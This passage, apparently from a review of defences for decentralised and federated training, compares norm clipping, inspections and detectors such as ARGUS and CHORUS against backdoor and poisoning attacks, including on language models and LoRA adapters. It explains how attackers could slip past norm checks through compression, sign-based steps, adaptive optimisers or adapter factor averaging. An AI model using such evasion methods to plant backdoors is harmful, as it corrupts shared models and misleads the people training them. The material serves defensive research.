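Their solution was to clip neighbours' updates at 0.1 and the client's own update at 1. After 200 rounds, the attack success rate was 0 and accuracy was 96%. Clients had 12 neighbours on average. The clipped updates of 12 neighbours can add up to a norm of 1.2 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.35 if they are at right angles to each other, so a client learns mostly from its own data. That suited these clients, which each had 5,200 examples with an even mix of digits, but a client with little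 data needs its neighbours' updates more. The defence also stopped the backdoor when clients had moderately different data, though training was slower.

On CIFAR-10, clipping from the first round could keep the clients' models from reaching a common starting point, so Syros and colleagues switched it off for roughly the first 50 rounds. This leaves clients unprotected during those rounds. Tighter limits on neighbours contained the attack but reduced accuracy more. The researchers did not test an attacker that knew about the two limits.

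### Detection by several neighbours

In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) retested the two-limit defence and compared it with their own detector, ARGUS. They used 16 clients, two of them malicious, and each client had three neighbours.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Two limits | ARGUS | Accuracy, no defence | Two limits | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 78.0% | 29.3% | 6.9% | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% |
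| CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 72.4% | 24.9% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 53.3% |
| FEMNIST | 99.8% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 46.9% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 20.0% | 43.3% |

The two limits weakened every attack but also lowered accuracy on every dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the limits, because the researchers tested them on other models and a sparser network using the values 0.1 and 1, which Syros and colleagues had chosen for a digit classifier. But the researchers point out that nobody has given a rule for choosing these values, so a new user would also have difficulty setting them.

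With ARGUS, a client checks each model a neighbour sends by looking for a small patch of pixels that makes the model give one particular answer. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found a similar patch. The patches they find look much the same if the trigger is real, but tend to look random if unusual data caused a false alarm. Checking with neighbours makes clients much less likely to reject honest updates by mistake. When clients differed most, a client acting on its own suspicions rejected over 80% of all updates, compared with 14% when neighbours had to agree. The method searches only for small patches in images, so it doesn't cover backdoors triggered by natural features such as a car's colour.

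A backdoor in such a network is hard to remove once it has spread. In a test with one attacker and no defence, the attacker stopped after 100 rounds, and the attack success rate fell by only 30 percentage points over the next 80 rounds. Even when honest clients rejected three quarters of the malicious updates, the attack success rate reached 34% on average. A defence that only reduces the number of malicious updates may therefore not be enough.

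### Training with strangers' computers

Some projects pool computers from volunteers or paid participants to train a model that none of them could afford alone. The data are usually public, so participants have no private examples to protect, and others can check their work.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines clipping with inspections. Each client averages one slice of everyone's gradients using centred clipping, which limits how far any one gradient can pull the result from a common centre. Attackers could still shift the average slightly at every step, so randomly chosen clients recompute other clients' gradients, and the group bans anyone caught cheating. The check works because a known random seed determines which examples each client must use.

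In the main tests, seven of 16 clients were malicious. If one client inspects another at each step, and malicious inspectors never report anything, the group needs about 37 steps on average to catch all seven. This fits the experiments, where the group usually banned them within 150 steps. On CIFAR-10, one inspection per step stopped every attack except one that hid small changes within the normal variation of honest gradients. That attack required two inspections per step, or an eighth of the computing power. Without an attack, the stricter of two clipping settings lowered the final accuracy by 0.6 points.

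Gorbunov and colleagues also trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters. Some attacks raised its error considerably, but it recovered in much less time than retraining from scratch would have taken. They did not test the attack that uses small hidden changes on this model, because it was hard to run efficiently across real machines. All the attacks were untargeted. Banning an attacker might do less against a backdoor, which can remain in the model after the attacker has gone.

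More recent projects train much larger models and let anyone join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays clients in cryptocurrency tokens for useful updates. A participant called a validator measures how much an update lowers the model's error on a random sample of text, and the average includes only updates from the 15 clients with the best scores.

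The validator can test only a few clients per round, so a client with a good score could send one enormous update before its score drops. Gauntlet therefore rescales every update to the same norm. Unlike clipping, this also lengthens short updates, so each of the 15 clients has exactly the same weight. Lidin and colleagues expect honest clients' updates to have similar norms anyway, because the clients train on random samples of the same data.

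The Gauntlet paper describes training a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. It reports that giving updates equal norms greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious clients, but gives no figures. Its simulations of the scoring included a client that trained on twice the usual data and one that had fallen three steps behind, but none that deliberately poisoned its updates.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring system to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They scaled updates relative to the median norm so that no participant could dominate a round. On average, 24.4 clients submitted updates each round and 16.9 had theirs included in the combined update, with a maximum of 20. At least 70 different participants contributed during the run. The finished model scored about as well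 on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centres.

| System | Size of language model | What happens to oversized updates | Tests against attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbunov and colleagues | About 18 million parameters | Centred clipping, with inspections and bans | Untargeted attacks, 7 of 16 clients malicious |
| Gauntlet | 1.2 billion | Scoring, then scaling to equal norms | No figures reported |
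| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | Scoring, then scaling relative to the median norm | None reported |

The largest of these models is about 4,000 times the size of the one researchers tested against attackers. A successful open run shows that the system coped with the updates its participants sent, but nobody knows whether any of them tried to plant a backdoor.

Backdoors are a concern here. One attacker among 20 clients makes up 5% of a round, far more than the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones. The score depends on ordinary text, so a backdoor with a rare trigger may not lower it. Payment encourages people who want money to behave well, but someone planting a backdoor can accept it too. However, joining the Covenant run required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which limits how many people could attack and how many identities each could afford.

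Participants can also split the work by each training different layers of the model. A norm bound is harder to set in this arrangement because participants update different parameters. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in such a system. A trigger word cut the share of responses that passed the alignment test from 80% to 6%, and the attack still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

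### What a norm means after compression

Updates to large models are too big to send over ordinary internet connections at full size. In the Covenant run, each client sent only the 64 largest entries out of every 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, which made updates more than 146 times smaller. *Covenant-72B* uses this method, SparseLoCo, from earlier work. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains that the reward system scores participants only on their compressed updates.

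The norm of a compressed update depends on how concentrated the original was. If all entries have the same size, sending one in 64 leaves an eighth of the norm. If a few entries account for nearly all the change, almost the whole norm remains. Two honest clients whose full updates have the same norm can therefore send compressed updates with very different norms, and an attacker can put all the norm that the test allows into the entries it sends.

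Clients also save what they don't send and add it to later updates. In the Covenant run, they kept 95% of the saved amount from one round to the next. An entry that changes by 1 per round but is never large enough to send can therefore build up to almost 20. An update's norm then reflects many rounds of training, so an honest client may suddenly send an update with a large norm. If other participants clip an update after receiving it, the sender doesn't know what they removed and can't save it for later, so clipping can discard information that the compression method was designed to keep.

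Having the server choose the entries removes some of this difficulty. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm in which the server tells all clients to send the same entries, so it can compare the same parameters across clients, and attackers can't choose where to concentrate their change. The researchers tested it against two standard untargeted attacks.

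### When the optimiser rescales the average

The influence bound $fB/m$ limits how far malicious clients can move the average. It limits their effect on the model only if the optimiser changes the model by a fixed multiple of that average, which many optimisers do not do.

Gauntlet keeps only the sign of each entry in the average, so every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Suppose 14 honest clients and one attacker send updates of norm 1, the honest updates are at right angles to each other, and the entries of their sum follow a normal distribution. The half of the entries closest to zero account for about a fourteenth of the sum's squared norm. An attacker that knew the sum could cancel these entries and reverse about half of the signs. This would change the step by 1.4 times the length of the honest step, whereas if Gauntlet didn't take signs, the attacker's update would be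 27% as long as the honest clients' combined update.

Equal norms don't guarantee that one client in 15 has only a fifteenth of the effect, though this is a worst case. Honest clients' updates usually agree in part, compression restricts which entries the attacker can change, and the validator might give such an update a bad score.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each parameter's change by its typical recent size. If one parameter usually changes by 0.001 and another by 0.1, both take steps of similar size. An attacker can therefore have a large effect on the first parameter with an entry that adds very little to the malicious update's norm. Halving all updates makes almost no difference to the steps once the optimiser has adjusted, so a tight clipping limit may not slow either honest training or the attack. The steps still depend on each client's share of the average.

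LAMB, the optimiser that Gorbunov and colleagues used for ALBERT-large, also sets the length of each layer's step according to the length of that layer's parameters. Their experiment is therefore evidence that clipping can help with an adaptive optimiser, at least when inspections soon remove the attackers. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) tests normalised momentum, which also rescales steps, on tasks that include predicting text one character at a time. The attackers reversed their gradients, trained on wrong labels, or behaved honestly before turning malicious, but none tried to plant a backdoor.

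In the Covenant run, only the clients used an adaptive optimiser, for their 30 local steps per round. The shared model then moved by the plain average of their updates, or later by 65% of it, so the influence bound still applied. Using an adaptive optimiser locally may even help a norm bound, because it makes step sizes depend less on gradient size, so honest clients' updates should have more similar norms.

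### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Organisations that want to adapt an existing language model together usually don't exchange updates to all its parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA .$$

$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $a$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 8$, clients train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They send only $A$ and $B$, which together are called the adapter, but the model's behaviour depends on the product $BA$.

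The norm of an update to the factors can be a poor guide to the change in the product. If a client adds $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ to the factors, the product changes by

$$B\,\delta_A + \delta_B A + \delta_B\,\delta_A ,$$

so the effect depends on how large the factors already are. Take the simplest case, in which both factors are single numbers. If both are 0.1 and rise by 0.1, the product grows by 0.03. If both are 10 and rise by 0.1, it grows by 2.01. The two updates have the same norm, but the second has 67 times the effect.

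The factors can also differ while the product stays the same. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have the product 1, but their norms are 1.4 and 10. A norm test could reject an honest client with the second pair even though its model behaves exactly like one with the first.

Many systems average $A$ and $B$ separately, which causes a further problem. Suppose one client sends $B = 2$ and $A = 0$, and another sends $B = 0$ and $A = 2$. Each product is 0, so neither adapter changes the model. The averages are 1 and 1, and their product is 1. Checking each client's product would therefore miss a change that appears only after averaging.

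*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap between what systems check and what changes the model. A single malicious client can carry it out by steering the averaged factors gradually over many rounds, without a large change in any one round.

A norm bound can still help if it applies to the whole factors instead of the updates to them, because the norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. If every client's $A$ and $B$ have norm at most 2, so do their averages, and their product $BA$ has norm at most 4 before scaling. Alternatively, the server can average the clients' products and clip each client's change to its product, though the average may no longer fit into an adapter of the original size.

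There seems to be little published evidence on how well a plain norm bound protects adapter training. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) assumes that attackers keep their adapters close to the shared one to avoid detection, so a simple test for large deviations would be of limited use against them. *FedLNS* (2026) lists norm bounds among the earlier defences and notes that one detector designed for adapters needs labelled examples of honest and malicious updates.

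The size of the adapter may matter too. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) measured accuracy under an untargeted attack that makes small changes to many parameters. Raising the adapter's rank $r$ from 4 to 8 improved accuracy by 2.42%, and raising it to 16 added only 0.35%. Accuracy fell at higher ranks, which the paper attributes partly to the extra room for hiding malicious changes.

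Poisoned data can also reach clients that follow the rules. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and colleagues spread poisoned examples, which made up less than 10% of the training data, across honest clients. The backdoors succeeded more than 85% of the time, and existing defences designed to find malicious clients failed. If most clients hold a little poisoned data, no update needs to stand out from the others in length or direction.

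*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested adapter defences on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Sixteen clients each exchanged adapters with three neighbours, and one attacker trained its model to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Without a defence, the attack success rate on the attacker's neighbours reached 48 to 63%. In one setting the rate stayed near zero for about ten rounds before rising sharply, so a short trial run could have missed the attack.

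They did not test clipping. Their main comparison was with AlignIns, the direction test by Xu and colleagues, which rejected 34 to 37% of honest adapters and missed 3 to 25% of the attacker's. The false alarms are weak evidence about the original method, because this version required each client to reject one of its three neighbours in every round, whether or not any was malicious.

Their own detector, CHORUS, examines an adapter's behaviour rather than its norm. A client prompts each neighbour's adapter with an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it. The client also looks for refusal sentences that the adapter seems to have memorised, and shares the results with the sender's other neighbours. In the main tests, CHORUS caught every malicious adapter, rejected at most 4.7% of honest ones and kept the attack success rate at or below 2.2%. Training took three to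 four times as long. The tests cover only backdoors that cause refusals, and the first check depends on recognising typical refusal phrases, so detecting a backdoor that makes the model give false answers would need a different check.
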